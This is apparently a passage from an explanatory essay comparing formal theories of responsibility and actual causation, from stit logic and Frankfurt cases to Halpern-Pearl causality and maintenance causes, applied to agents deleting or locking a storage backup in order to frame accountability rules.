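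With successive moves, even the definition of prevention fails. In the outcome where the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses, the Governor is counterfactually responsible for Beach's imprisonment, so the formula should be true of him. But on Shi's definition he doesn't see to Beach's freedom in any outcome, because the Board could have stopped him at the start. That he doesn't see to it is therefore settled, and nobody sees to what is settled, so the formula is false. Shi proves that in these games neither form of responsibility can be defined through the other, so no other formula would work. A language for accountability rules therefore needs a separate operator for each.

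The operators can also apply to one another. When the Governor refuses, the Board is counterfactually responsible for the Governor's being responsible, since it could have spared him the decision by denying the petition. Shi suggests such nesting for cases in which the agent who acted is not a proper subject of responsibility, as with young children and their guardians or autonomous agents and their designers. The nesting works only for prevention, because on Shi's definition no agent is ever responsible for seeing to another agent's responsibility.

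### Frankfurt's objection

Frankfurt argued that a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided. In his best-known case, Jones decides for his own reasons to do something that a man called Black wants him to do. Black is ready to make Jones do it if Jones shows any sign of deciding otherwise, but Jones never does, so Black doesn't intervene. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black had no influence on what happened.

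A storage system can easily contain a component that plays Black's role. Suppose A can delete the backup or leave it alone, B is not involved, and a clean-up script runs after A's move and deletes the backup if A hasn't. A deletes it, so the script does nothing. A could not have prevented the loss, so A is not counterfactually responsible for it, even though A sent the only deletion command.

Under the weak test, the verdict depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the script's actual moves fixed, it still does nothing when A leaves the backup alone, so the backup survives. Parker and colleagues fix the other agents' actions, so A is responsible if the script counts as an agent. If we instead hold the script's rule fixed, the script deletes the backup when A doesn't, so A is not responsible. Under De Giacomo and colleagues' definition, A is responsible unless the specification of A's environment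 includes the rule. That can't be right, because it means an engineer can clear A by documenting the script properly.

Seeing to it concerns what A guaranteed, but the objection can still apply because the negative condition requires a history on which the result doesn't occur. If we model the script as a mechanism that never fails, the backup is lost on every history, so the loss is settled and A doesn't see to it even by deleting the file. If we model the script as an agent that might have held back, the backup survives on one history, and A does see to its loss. A still couldn't have prevented the loss, but the negative condition doesn't require that A could.

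The clemency case has the same structure. If the Governor would have refused anyway, the Board couldn't have freed Beach by recommending clemency, but under Shi's definition a Board that denies the petition is still responsible for seeing to his imprisonment. If the law obliged the Governor to refuse every petition, the Board would no longer be responsible. Frankfurt's objection therefore applies directly to prevention, but applies to seeing to it only when the backstop is certain. Still, the verdict on A depends awkwardly on how a designer chose to model a script that never ran.

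One reply from defenders of the principle is to describe more precisely what the agent is responsible for. A could not have prevented the loss of the backup but could have avoided sending a deletion command, and a specification can refer to that command. Peter van Inwagen argued similarly that if the same result had come about through different causes, it would have been a different event, so the agent could have prevented the one that took place. Bentzen discusses van Inwagen's arguments in a chapter on Frankfurt's examples. The reply works well for the script case, because the script, not A, would have deleted the file. It works less well for Jones, because Black would have made Jones perform the act. Jones could only have avoided acting *without Black's interference*, and critics such as John Martin Fischer consider that too slight an alternative to make him responsible.

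Another reply disputes that the case can arise. Black has to know in advance what Jones will do. If an earlier sign settles it, the story assumes that Jones's decision was determined, and many defenders of the principle deny that a determined decision can be free. Otherwise, Black cannot step in before Jones decides, and Jones could have done otherwise. Stit theory suits this reply because Bentzen takes free will to presuppose indeterminism, and independence prevents one agent from removing another's choice within a single moment. But the reply doesn't help with the clean-up script, which runs only after A has chosen and so doesn't depend on predicting the choice.

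The remaining option is to concede Frankfurt's point and stop looking for alternatives open to the agent. A is then responsible because its command removed the file, and the script is not responsible, because it never ran. To apply that rule, the operator must work out which events in the log produced the loss.

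## Test three: did the agent's action cause the result?

One way to find which events in a log caused a loss is to ask what would have happened without each of them. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*. Under this test, a deletion command caused the loss of a backup if the backup would have survived without it. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) notes that most recent definitions of actual causation, going back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1973 work, build on this idea.

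The but-for test fails when a second event would have produced the same result. Assume for now that A has no lock, and that A and B both send a deletion command. A's command arrives first and deletes the file, and B's arrives a moment later. Without A's command, B's would have deleted the file, so the test doesn't count A's command as a cause. Philosophers call this *preemption*. In their standard example, a version of the Suzy and Billy story, her rock shatters the bottle just before his equally accurate rock gets there. We still want to say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and that A's command deleted the file.

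### Structural equations

Halpern and Pearl handle preemption with structural equations, which state how each variable in a model depends on others. Factors outside the model, such as the instructions that led A and B to act, set the values of the *exogenous* variables. The equations set the values of the *endogenous* variables, and they work in only one direction. If X = Y + U is the equation for X, changing Y changes X, but changing X doesn't necessarily change Y. Halpern considers only models without feedback loops, in which the equations have exactly one solution for each setting of the exogenous variables.

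We work out what would have happened by *intervention*, which means replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and solving the remaining equations again.

The simplest model of the two deletion commands has three endogenous variables: whether A sends a command, whether B sends one, and whether the file is gone. The file is gone if either agent sends a command. This model cannot represent which command arrived first. A better one has two more variables, for whether each command actually removes the file, and these equations:

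- A's command removes the file if A sends it.
- B's command removes the file if B sends it and A's command has not removed the file.
- The file is gone if either command removes it.

Halpern and Pearl's equations for the bottle have the same form, with rocks that hit in place of commands that remove.

### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published one definition of actual cause in 2001 and another in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. According to BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of his book on the subject for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he presents the modified version as his best. It counts X = x as an actual cause of a result φ if three conditions hold:

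- **AC1.** X = x and φ both occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables such that φ would have been false if X had taken some other value while the variables in W kept their actual values.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X consists of several variables, each of them is *part of a cause*. AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of the cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

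In the preemption case, A sent its command and the file is gone, so AC1 holds. For AC2, let W contain a single variable, whether B's command removes the file. It actually doesn't, so we hold that fixed and suppose that A sends nothing. The file then survives, so AC2 holds. A's command is a single event, so AC3 holds too, and the command is a cause. B's command fails AC2 because if B sends nothing, A's command still removes the file, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

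To clear up the case, we have to imagine that B sends a deletion command and the file is there, but the command doesn't remove it. This is an odd step, because that could not happen in the system described. Halpern justifies it by saying that people argue in just this way. To show that Suzy and not Billy broke the bottle, they point out that her rock hit it and his didn't.

If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also a cause under this definition. The 2001 and 2005 versions let the variables in W take values they didn't actually have, which led to bad verdicts. In one counterexample, a man loads a colleague's gun but the colleague doesn't shoot, and a prisoner dies because a third man loads and fires his own gun. Under the 2001 version, loading the unused gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the colleague had fired and the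 third man hadn't.

Now suppose the two deletion commands take effect at the same instant. Under the modified definition, neither command is a cause by itself, because the file would have been deleted without it. Removing both commands saves the file, so the two together are the cause, and each is part of it. Under the older versions, each command is a cause by itself. If the system had instead required both agents to confirm a deletion, stopping either one would have saved the file, and each command would be a cause under every version. Halpern considers it arguably an advantage that the modified definition distinguishes these two situations. He also observes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in his sense. An accountability rule based on this definition should therefore cover agents whose actions were parts of causes.

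### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number, the *degree of responsibility*. The degree is 0 if the action is not a cause of the result. If it is a cause, the degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the result depended on that action.

Their example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, any of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. If the vote is 11–0, five other voters must switch before one person's vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. In a vote of 1,001–0, each voter has degree 1/501. These calculations use the 2001 definition, under which each of the eleven voters is a cause of the 11–0 victory. Under the modified definition, any six voters together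 are a cause of that victory, since six switches would reverse it, and dividing 1 by the size of that group again gives 1/6.

When A and B delete the file at the same instant, each has degree 1/2, and if ten agents had done so, each would have degree 1/10. An operator should be careful about treating these numbers as shares of the blame. Each of the ten did exactly what a lone deleter would have done, and its degree is low only because the other nine would all have had to act differently for the result to depend on it. The degree also doesn't track the size of a contribution. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers two voters who back the winner, one controlling 1,000 votes and the other controlling one. If the first can split his votes evenly between the candidates, the second has degree 1/2, because that single change would make his one vote decisive.

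Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports evidence that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. Chockler and Halpern also propose it as a measure of fault tolerance. If a component has degree 1 for keeping a system working, its failure would bring the system down. If any one of three copies is enough to restore a customer's data, each copy has degree 1/3 and the data can survive the loss of two. The definition deliberately leaves out intentions and the agent's alternatives, which Chockler and Halpern accept are needed for moral judgements.

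### Finding causes in an action history

A rival approach starts from the log and uses the *situation calculus*, a logic in which every change comes from a named action and a *situation* is a history of the actions performed so far. Axioms state when each action is possible and what it changes. Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski defined cause in this logic in 2018, and later work has built on this. Their definition applies to effects that were false at the start of the history and true at the end, so researchers call the causes it finds *achievement causes*. The causes of a condition staying true need separate treatment.

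The *primary cause* is the action that turned the effect from false to true, provided that no later action turned it back (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, give a plain statement of the idea). Consider this log:

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | A removes the file's write protection |
| 1 | A deletes the file |
| 2 | B checks the disk's free space |
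| 3 | B sends a deletion command |

A deletes the file at step 1 and it is not restored, so A's deletion is the primary cause. B's command changes nothing, so it is not a cause. The order of events settles the preemption case without having to imagine B's command failing. If an engineer had restored the file at step 2, B's deletion would have been the primary cause of the final loss, and A's would not have been a cause.

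Earlier actions can also be causes if they made the primary cause possible or effective. To find them, one takes the history before step 1 and looks for the cause of a new effect, namely that A's deletion is possible and would leave the file gone. The write protection made this false at the start, and removing the protection at step 0 made it true, so the removal is an indirect cause. One repeats the search backward until no earlier actions remain. The resulting *causal chain* does not include B's check of the free space.

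This test is based on what happened, so it handles chance better than seeing to it does. A one-in-a-million risk that a deletion would time out doesn't clear A if the deletion went through. The test is hard to apply only when the log records the commands but not their outcomes. For such cases, Khan and colleagues distinguish an action that *certainly* caused the effect, because it was a cause under every possible outcome of the recorded commands, from one that only *possibly* did.

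### Simultaneous moves

Karimian and colleagues extend Batusov and Soutchanski's definition to agents who move together. In their version of the bottle example, Suzy's stones are small, so she needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs only one.

| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | picks up stones | does something else |
| 1 | throws | picks up a stone |
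| 2 | does something else | does something else |
| 3 | throws | throws |

The bottle breaks at step 3. Treating each row as a single joint action gives a chain of steps 0, 1 and 3. The chain correctly leaves out step 2, but it includes Billy's action at step 0, which had nothing to do with the bottle.

Karimian and colleagues remove irrelevant moves by replacing them with *wait*, which has no effects, and keeping only a minimal set of moves that is enough to produce the effect. At step 3 either throw is enough, so there are two such sets, and working backward from each gives one chain. In the first, Suzy picks up her stones at step 0 and throws at steps 1 and 3. In the second, Billy picks up his stone at step 1 and throws at step 3. Neither chain contains both final throws, because a set with both would not be minimal.

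Another example is a history with preemption. Both children pick up stones at step 0, and Suzy throws at steps 1 and 2 and breaks the bottle. Billy throws at step 3, and his throw does not appear in any chain.

On this definition, a group is causally responsible if a single complete chain includes a move other than waiting by every member. In the first history, Suzy and Billy are therefore each responsible individually, but not as a group. If only the two final throws are considered, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition would instead treat them as one joint cause with two parts.

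The difference arises because Karimian and colleagues look for the fewest moves that were enough to produce the result, while Halpern looks for the fewest whose change would have avoided it. Suppose a candidate needs six votes out of ten and gets seven. Under the first definition, any six of the seven supporters form a cause. Under the second, any two do, because the candidate would have lost if two supporters had defected. Both definitions give an auditor the same seven contributors, but they give different answers about which agents acted as a group.

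### When an agent does nothing

If A gets its lock back, the two approaches also disagree about individual agents. Karimian and colleagues enforce their rule that doing nothing is never an actual cause by ignoring any agent that only waits in a chain. In a Halpern–Pearl model, not acting is one value of a variable, and the definition treats it like any other value.

The table gives the verdicts for the three profiles in which the backup is lost, assuming that simultaneous commands take effect together. The Halpern–Pearl column uses two variables for A, one for whether it sends a deletion command and one for whether it locks the file.

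| Profile | Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Karimian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| (delete, delete) | A's command, B's command and A's failure to lock are each part of a cause | A's command; separately, B's command |
| (delete, leave) | A's command | A's command |
| (leave, delete) | B's command and A's failure to lock are each a cause | B's command |

When both agents delete the file, B appears in both columns. Only A appears under seeing to it and the two prevention tests, even though B sent the same command. When A leaves the file and B deletes it (leave, delete), Karimian and colleagues' definition is the only one so far under which B alone is accountable, which is probably what most operators would expect.

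Counting omissions as causes has an awkward consequence in large systems. If twenty more agents could have locked the file and didn't, the loss depended on each failure, so each passes the but-for test and is a cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. That degree stays at 1 however many agents fail to act, whereas ten agents who delete the file simultaneously each have a degree of only a tenth.

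Omissions can also be parts of causes in less obvious ways. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim drinks it and lives. The antidote alone is not a cause of the survival, because there was no poison. But if the assassin had added poison and the bodyguard had not added the antidote, the victim would have died, so the antidote and the assassin's restraint are together a cause. Halpern finds this verdict not so unreasonable but accepts that intuitions differ. He and Christopher Hitchcock have a way to exclude such verdicts by considering how normal the imagined alternative is.

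Excluding omissions altogether causes problems when an agent's job is to keep renewing, checking or guarding something. Suppose a backup expires each night unless A renews it, and one night A doesn't. Most people would blame A's failure to renew. But Karimian and colleagues' model requires that waiting has no effects, so a designer has to represent the expiry as a move by something else, such as a timer, which is then the only cause of the loss. An agent that failed to do its job would not break a rule based only on this kind of cause, although the prevention test would still catch the failure.

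### Adding causal tests to stit

Stit describes an agent's options before anyone acts, and causal tests identify contributions afterwards. A specification can have both in one logic. *Causal Agency and Responsibility* (Baltag, Canavotto and Smets, 2021) extends stit with action types, such as deleting and locking, and a relation of *opposing* between types. For example, locking opposes deleting. An action can oppose another without preventing its result. If Alice pushes a trolley and Beth pushes it the other way, the trolley may still move.

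These additions let them express two tests from law, the but-for test and Richard Wright's NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). An action passes the NESS test if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without that action. When A and B send their commands together, each command is enough by itself, so each passes the NESS test. This is true even in the version without the lock, where neither passes the but-for test.

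Baltag and colleagues then define three new stit operators, for *potential*, *strong* and *plain* responsibility. Potential responsibility depends on what an action of the given type would be expected to produce, and the other two also require an actual cause. An action passes a causal test in this logic only if its result was not already settled, so the negative condition is built in. The notion of an expected result may also help with omissions. Leaving a file alone would not be expected to destroy it, so A would presumably not be responsible in (leave, delete), and no general rule that doing nothing is never a cause would be needed.

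The two families of causal test are closely related. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time. It also shows that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions. There is less work on translating directly between stit and causal models. *Developing Stit Models For Causal Models*, a master's thesis that set out to interpret stit in terms of causal models, says that few people have studied the connection.

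### Restating achievement causes as counterfactuals

The situation-calculus definition of a cause doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise. Some researchers see that as a weakness, partly because experiments suggest that people judge causes by imagining alternatives. Two recent papers try to add a comparison with those alternatives.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, define the cause of an effect as the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two requirements. The effect must stay true from the end of that stretch onward, and it must be false at the end of the history if one removes the stretch and any later actions that are impossible without it. If a robot picks up a fragile object, drops it and then picks up a second object, the first two actions together are the cause of the first object being broken.

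Liu and Belle prove that their cause contains every action in Batusov and Soutchanski's chain. It can also contain other actions, which again causes problems in cases of preemption. If A deletes the file and B then sends a deletion command that has no effect, removing only A's action would let B's command delete the file, so the cause has to include both. In another example, the robot breaks one object and then picks up, chills and drops another. The effect is that at least one object is broken. Under the definition, the cause is picking up and dropping the first object as well as picking up the second, since the robot could not have broken the second without picking it up. Liu and Belle acknowledge these results. The definition is simple, but an auditor can't use it to determine which of two competing agents did the damage.

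In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) do not count preempted actions as causes. They study effects that build up continuously, such as a temperature rising past a limit. Similarly, an agent on a storage system may start a job that slowly fills a disk, and writes fail only hours later, after many unrelated commands. On their account, the primary cause is the action that started the process under way when the value crossed the limit.

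To check this counterfactually, they replace the cause with an action that does nothing, and do the same to every preempted action, meaning any action that would have produced the effect in the cause's absence. They prove that the effect then disappears, as long as no relevant process was running at the start and the remaining actions are still possible. This is a useful consistency result but not an independent test of causation, because finding the preempted actions requires applying the definition of primary cause again to the history without the original cause. Somebody who rejected the definition would have no reason to accept the list of actions to remove.

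### The choice of variables

Liu and Belle's main criticism of the Halpern–Pearl approach is that its results depend heavily on how one models the situation. For example, two models of the same storage system can disagree about whether B is accountable, depending on how they represent the lock. In the table above, A has one variable for deleting and another for locking, and B's command is part of a cause when both agents delete the file. Suppose the engineer instead gives A a single variable with the values "delete", "leave" and "lock". Changing it from "delete" to "lock" saves the file even though B sends its command. A's action is now a cause by itself, so by AC3 B's command isn't part of one, and B is no longer accountable.

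In a similar case from Halpern, an engineer flips a switch, so a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. If a single variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If each track has its own variable, one can hold "not on the left track" fixed, imagine the switch unflipped, and conclude that the train would not have arrived, which makes flipping the switch a cause. Halpern would exclude this verdict too on grounds of normality, because trains don't usually skip both tracks.

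Halpern (2014) gives a more general reply in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*. He argues that each disputed example is ambiguous between two stories that prompt different intuitions, and that extra variables in the model show which story is meant. In one example, a lamp has three switches, each with three positions. In the first story, the lamp comes on when at least two switches are in the same position. In the second, it comes on when some position has no switch in it. These rules always give the same result, but they describe different mechanisms. If two switches match and the third doesn't, the third seems irrelevant in the first story and relevant in the second.

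Liu and Belle reply that extra variables can amount to cheating. A variable for "A's command removed the file" nearly writes the verdict into the model, and when competing sequences of actions overlap, it is unclear how many such variables are needed. The first complaint has less force for a storage system than for a philosopher's example, because the system can record whether a command removed the file or the file was already missing. The variable then represents evidence and not just the modeller's opinion. But no log entry can show whether A's options should be one variable or two.

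The situation calculus has the same problem, although Liu and Belle count its standard way of modelling as an advantage. Somebody still has to decide how finely to divide time. Under Karimian and colleagues' definition, two deletion commands are each a cause if the log puts them in the same step, but only the first is a cause if they are in consecutive steps. Whether B is accountable may therefore depend on whether the clock counts in seconds or milliseconds. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of cause is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. This is a reason to fix a specification's variables and time step before the agents start work, when nobody knows whom a particular choice would favour.

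## Conditions that already hold

A condition such as "as long as the backup survives" already holds when the agents start work and should still hold when they finish. So far, the three tests have mostly dealt with losses, where something changed and someone may be responsible. When the backup survives, it is less clear what there is to explain, or whether an agent that did nothing deserves any credit. An operator still needs an answer to distinguish an agent that protected the backup from one that was lucky.

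### Four acts and four forbearances

Von Wright drew the basic distinctions in the chapter *Act and Ability* of his 1963 book *Norm and Action*. He takes a single state of affairs, such as a door being open, and asks what an agent can do about it. The answer depends on whether the state holds now and whether it would hold later if the agent did nothing. This gives four cases, each with one act and one *forbearance*, his word for not doing something one is able to do.

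| The state now, and its future without action | Act | Forbearance |
|---|---|---|
| holds, but would vanish | preserving it | letting it vanish |
| holds, and would remain | destroying it | letting it remain |
| doesn't hold, and would stay absent | producing it | letting it stay absent |
| doesn't hold, but would come about | suppressing it | letting it come about |

If a spring would pull an open door shut, an agent can preserve the door's open state by holding it. Without a spring, the door stays open anyway, so an agent can close it but cannot preserve its open state. In the next chapter, *The Logic of Action*, von Wright concludes that an agent never has the opportunity both to preserve a state and to destroy it on the same occasion.

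Since the backup already exists, only the top two rows apply to it. Forbidding an agent to destroy the backup rules out deleting it, while forbidding an agent to let it vanish requires the agent to step in when the backup is in danger. "As long as the backup survives" could mean either. An agent may also be able to destroy something without being able to preserve it, much as von Wright remarks that people can kill each other but cannot raise the dead. For example, B can delete the backup if A leaves it alone, but B has no lock.

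Whether the backup would vanish without action depends on what counts as action. For von Wright, a state changes "of itself" only through natural causes, such as the spring, and not through another agent. One of his reasons is a case in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. If, for each shooter, the other's shot counted as something that would happen anyway, neither would have killed the victim, but von Wright holds that each did.

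On this definition, the backup would remain on its own, because no disks fail in the example and the only danger comes from the agents. A's lock is therefore a case of what von Wright calls *hindering*, not of preserving the backup. Hindering means making it impossible for another agent to do something on a particular occasion. B keeps its general ability to delete files but can't delete this one now.

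Von Wright doesn't keep to this restriction throughout. He says that when another person is opening a window, one can forbear to "keep the window closed", which implies that one could have kept it closed against that person. The restriction is also hard to justify to a customer, who has no reason to care whether the danger comes from a worn-out disk or a careless agent. But without it, B's next move counts as part of what would happen anyway, so A has to predict that move to know whether locking the file would preserve it or whether the file would be safe without the lock.

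Von Wright's account and stit also differ on restraint. Von Wright counts an agent as able to do something if it usually succeeds when it tries, even if other agents sometimes interfere. So if B's deletions usually go through, B forbears to destroy the backup by leaving it alone. Under stit, this doesn't count as refraining from seeing to the loss. Von Wright's account has its own odd result. It counts trying and failing as forbearing, so B "lets the backup remain" even if it sends a deletion command and the lock blocks it. He accepts that one could instead define a failed attempt as something between doing and forbearing.

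### Maintaining in stit

Let X mean "at the next step". In stit, A maintains a condition p when

p ∧ [A]ᵈX p

is true: p is true now, and A sees to it that p is true next. The other acts have similar formulas. For example, A destroys p when p is true now and A sees to it that p is false next. Whether p is true now is already settled when A chooses, so it makes no difference whether that half of the formula stands inside or outside the operator.

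The formulas resemble von Wright's four acts but use a different *baseline*, the alternative conduct to which one compares what the agent did. Von Wright compares an act with what would happen without it. Stit's negative condition covers every possible alternative and holds if p fails on at least one history. A can therefore choose, at the same moment, between maintaining the backup by locking it and destroying it by deleting it, whereas von Wright would say that no occasion offers both options.

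The stit baseline also makes some credit very easy to earn. Suppose B loses access to the storage system and only A can still reach the backup. If A leaves the backup alone, the backup is certain to survive, and it could have been lost, because A could have deleted it. A therefore maintains the backup by doing nothing. Von Wright would say that A lets it remain. In stit, an agent that alone could damage something maintains it at every step at which the agent does no damage. Once B has access again, A no longer maintains the backup by leaving it alone, although A's conduct is the same.

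A designer who wants something closer to von Wright's idea can name a default action for each agent and add a third clause requiring that the default would not have ensured p. If A's default is to leave the file alone and only A has access, the default already ensures that the backup survives, so A can't maintain it, even by locking the file. When B has access too, the default doesn't ensure survival, and locking the file counts as maintaining the backup. A filter can still apply this rule before anyone moves, since the rule depends only on the table of outcomes. However, the designer has to choose the default, and the choice isn't always obvious. For an agent that renews a backup every night, the default could be to do nothing or to renew the backup as usual.

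### Threats and maintenance causes

When a backup survives, the log contains no achievement cause, because the backup was there from the start. Batusov and Soutchanski, in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality* (2018), ascribe such an effect to "an unknowable cause masked by the initial situation". Someone created the backup before the log began, and the log doesn't record who. This is a reasonable account of where the backup came from, but it doesn't identify who kept it safe. Khan and colleagues also assume that the effect was false before the first action, so work on achievement causes still has this gap.

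Batusov and Soutchanski fill the gap with *maintenance causes*, which are actions that protect a condition from a later threat. Their 2018 paper only describes the idea. In a set of slides, Batusov and Soutchanski (2019), in *Logical Foundations for Actual Causality*, give a definition. An action in the log is a *threat* to a condition if

- the condition was true just before the action and stayed true until the end of the log, and
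- there is some possible situation in which the same action would have made the condition false.

For each threat, one treats "the condition would survive this threat" as a new effect and looks for its achievement cause in the part of the log before the threat. That cause is a maintenance cause of the original condition.

Suppose A locks the backup at step 0 and B sends a command to delete it at step 1. The backup exists before and after B's command, but the command is a threat because it would have deleted an unlocked file. A's lock is the maintenance cause because the backup would not have survived such a command before step 0 but would survive one afterwards.

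Batusov and Soutchanski illustrate the definition with a requirement that at least two electrical signals be high. The same reasoning applies to a contract that requires at least two copies of a file. Suppose an agent makes three copies, one after another, and then deletes the first. Making the second copy fulfilled the requirement, so it is the achievement cause. The deletion is a threat, because it would have broken the contract if there had been only two copies. Making the third copy kept the requirement fulfilled after the deletion, so it is the maintenance cause.

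The search sometimes has to be repeated because something can also threaten the condition that protects the backup. For example, a nightly job might make the backup match a live folder, wiping the backup if the folder is empty. A setting turns the copying on or off.

| Step | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | A turns the copying off |
| 1 | B empties the live folder |
| 2 | The nightly job runs |

The job at step 2 threatens the backup, which would survive it if the copying was off or the folder was full. The folder was full at the start, so this new condition was true all along, and no action in the log achieved it. But emptying the folder at step 1 threatened the condition, which stayed true only because A had turned the copying off at step 0. That action is therefore a cause of the backup's survival. Batusov and Soutchanski's general definition of actual cause covers such cases by repeating the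 search for achievement causes and threats at each stage. They give an example with the same structure from an electronic circuit, in which the relevant action cannot be found without the general definition.

A maintenance cause always comes before the threat. If A instead restores the file after B has deleted it, the condition was false for a while, so restoring the file is an ordinary achievement cause. Together, the two kinds of cause cover protection and repair.

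An auditor using this definition needs to check how the log and the model treat failed commands. Every action in a history must have been possible when it took place. If the designer makes it impossible to delete a locked file, B's attempt can't appear in the history, so there is no threat and A gets no credit for the lock. To credit A, the model has to treat B's attempt as an action that took place and changed nothing. The auditor also needs to check when the log starts. If A locked the file before then, the file would have survived a deletion from the start, and the cause of its protection is again unknowable.

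The definition of a threat is also broad, since an action qualifies if it would do damage in even one possible situation, however remote. Few researchers seem to have developed the idea further. *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality* (Khan and Soutchanski, 2019) explains maintenance causes but then deals only with achievement causes, for simplicity.

### Three ways to keep the backup

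The backup survives in three of the six profiles. The Halpern–Pearl column below again uses two variables for A, one for deleting and one for locking. Maintenance causes require an order of events. For (lock, delete), the lock comes first, because only that order fits the stipulation that the lock always works.

| Profile | Sees to survival | Counterfactually responsible for survival | Causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition | Maintenance cause |
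|---|---|---|---|---|
| (leave, leave) | nobody | A | A's not deleting; B's not deleting | none |
| (lock, leave) | A | A | A's not deleting; the lock together with B's not deleting | none |
| (lock, delete) | A | A | A's not deleting; the lock | the lock |

When both agents leave the backup alone, nobody sees to its survival. Only A meets the counterfactual test, because only A could have forced the opposite result, although A and B did the same thing. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, each agent's restraint is a cause, because the backup would be gone if either had sent a deletion command. Nothing threatened the backup, so there is no maintenance cause.

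In (lock, leave), A sees to the backup's survival although no threat came. That is the right verdict for a filter that has to judge A's action in advance, when A doesn't know whether B will hold back. In hindsight, the lock made no difference, and it gets no credit under the definition of maintenance causes. A does get credit under the prevention tests, but only because A could have deleted the file and didn't. A would get the same credit for leaving the file alone, so an operator can't use these tests to reward an agent for taking precautions.

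In (lock, delete), A gets credit under every test that applies, and B gets none. The test for achievement causes doesn't apply, because the backup existed from the start. The lock counts as a cause by itself only in this case, because the backup would have been lost without it.

### The needless antidote

A's ability to delete the backup makes it hard to see what the lock contributes, so suppose A loses that ability. A can now lock the file or leave it alone, and B can delete it or leave it alone. The backup is lost only if A leaves it alone and B deletes it.

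This changes the verdicts on (lock, leave). A still sees to the backup's survival by locking it, but B now sees to it as well by leaving it alone, since that guarantees survival whatever A does. Neither agent gets credit under either version of the prevention test, because neither could have caused a loss given what the other did. Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the lock and B's restraint are each part of a joint cause.

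The case now has the same structure as Halpern's story of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned. The lock corresponds to the antidote, and B to the assassin who decides not to use the poison. Philosophers call such cases *bogus prevention*. Most people would say that the victim was never in danger and that the antidote had nothing to do with his survival. An operator would probably say the same about the lock.

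The equations of a causal model can't settle by themselves whether an agent's action caused an outcome. Gallow points out in *A Model-Invariant Theory of Singular Causation* that the same equations with the same values can describe either overdetermination or bogus prevention. Suppose two agents, neither of which has a lock, delete a file at the same instant. This is overdetermination, since the file is gone if A deletes it or B deletes it, and both do. In a case of bogus prevention, the file survives if A locks it or B refrains from deleting it, and both do. Each result has the form "X or Y", with X and Y both true. An operator would want to hold both deleters accountable and give the lock no credit, but a definition that uses only the equations and values has to treat the two cases alike.

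*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2015) adds to the Halpern–Pearl definition a ranking of possible worlds by how normal they are, where a world is one complete set of values for the variables. An imagined world can be used to show causation only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Counting the lock and B's restraint as a cause requires imagining that B deletes an unlocked backup. If agents on this system don't normally delete backups, that world is less normal than the actual one, and the conclusion no longer follows. When two agents delete the same file, the imagined world is one in which neither does. That world is more normal than what happened, so both commands remain parts of the cause.

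Normality also helps determine which omissions count as causes. Suppose B deletes a file that twenty other agents failed to lock. If it is normal for those agents to leave the file alone, a world in which one of them locks it is less normal than the actual world, so their failures do not count as causes, but B's deletion still does. If an agent whose job is to renew a backup every night fails to do so, a world in which it renews the backup is more normal than the actual world, so its failure is a cause. This is better for an operator than counting every omission or none of them.

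Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to compare causes, so causation becomes a matter of degree. A candidate ranks higher as a cause when the imagined world is more normal.

But "normal" can mean usual or proper. Suppose B often deletes backups that it has no permission to touch. If normality depends on how often something happens, B's deletion is quite normal, and A's lock again counts as part of the cause, even on a night when B does nothing. If normality depends on the rules, the lock still doesn't count. The specification's author has to decide which sense to use.

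Another difficulty is that a reliable guard would get no credit for stopping an attack. Suppose A has a duty to lock the file every evening, and one evening B tries to delete it. To show that the lock saved the file, we have to imagine a world where A didn't lock it. That world is less normal than the actual one, because A fails in its duty and B acts the same in both, so the lock no longer counts as a cause of the file's survival. *Normal Causes for Normal Effects* argues that Halpern and Hitchcock's way of excluding bogus prevention leaves their account open to counterexamples. In *Joseph Y. Halpern, Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book, Rosenberg and Glymour also complain that his discussion of normality compromises the basic idea of the definition in places.

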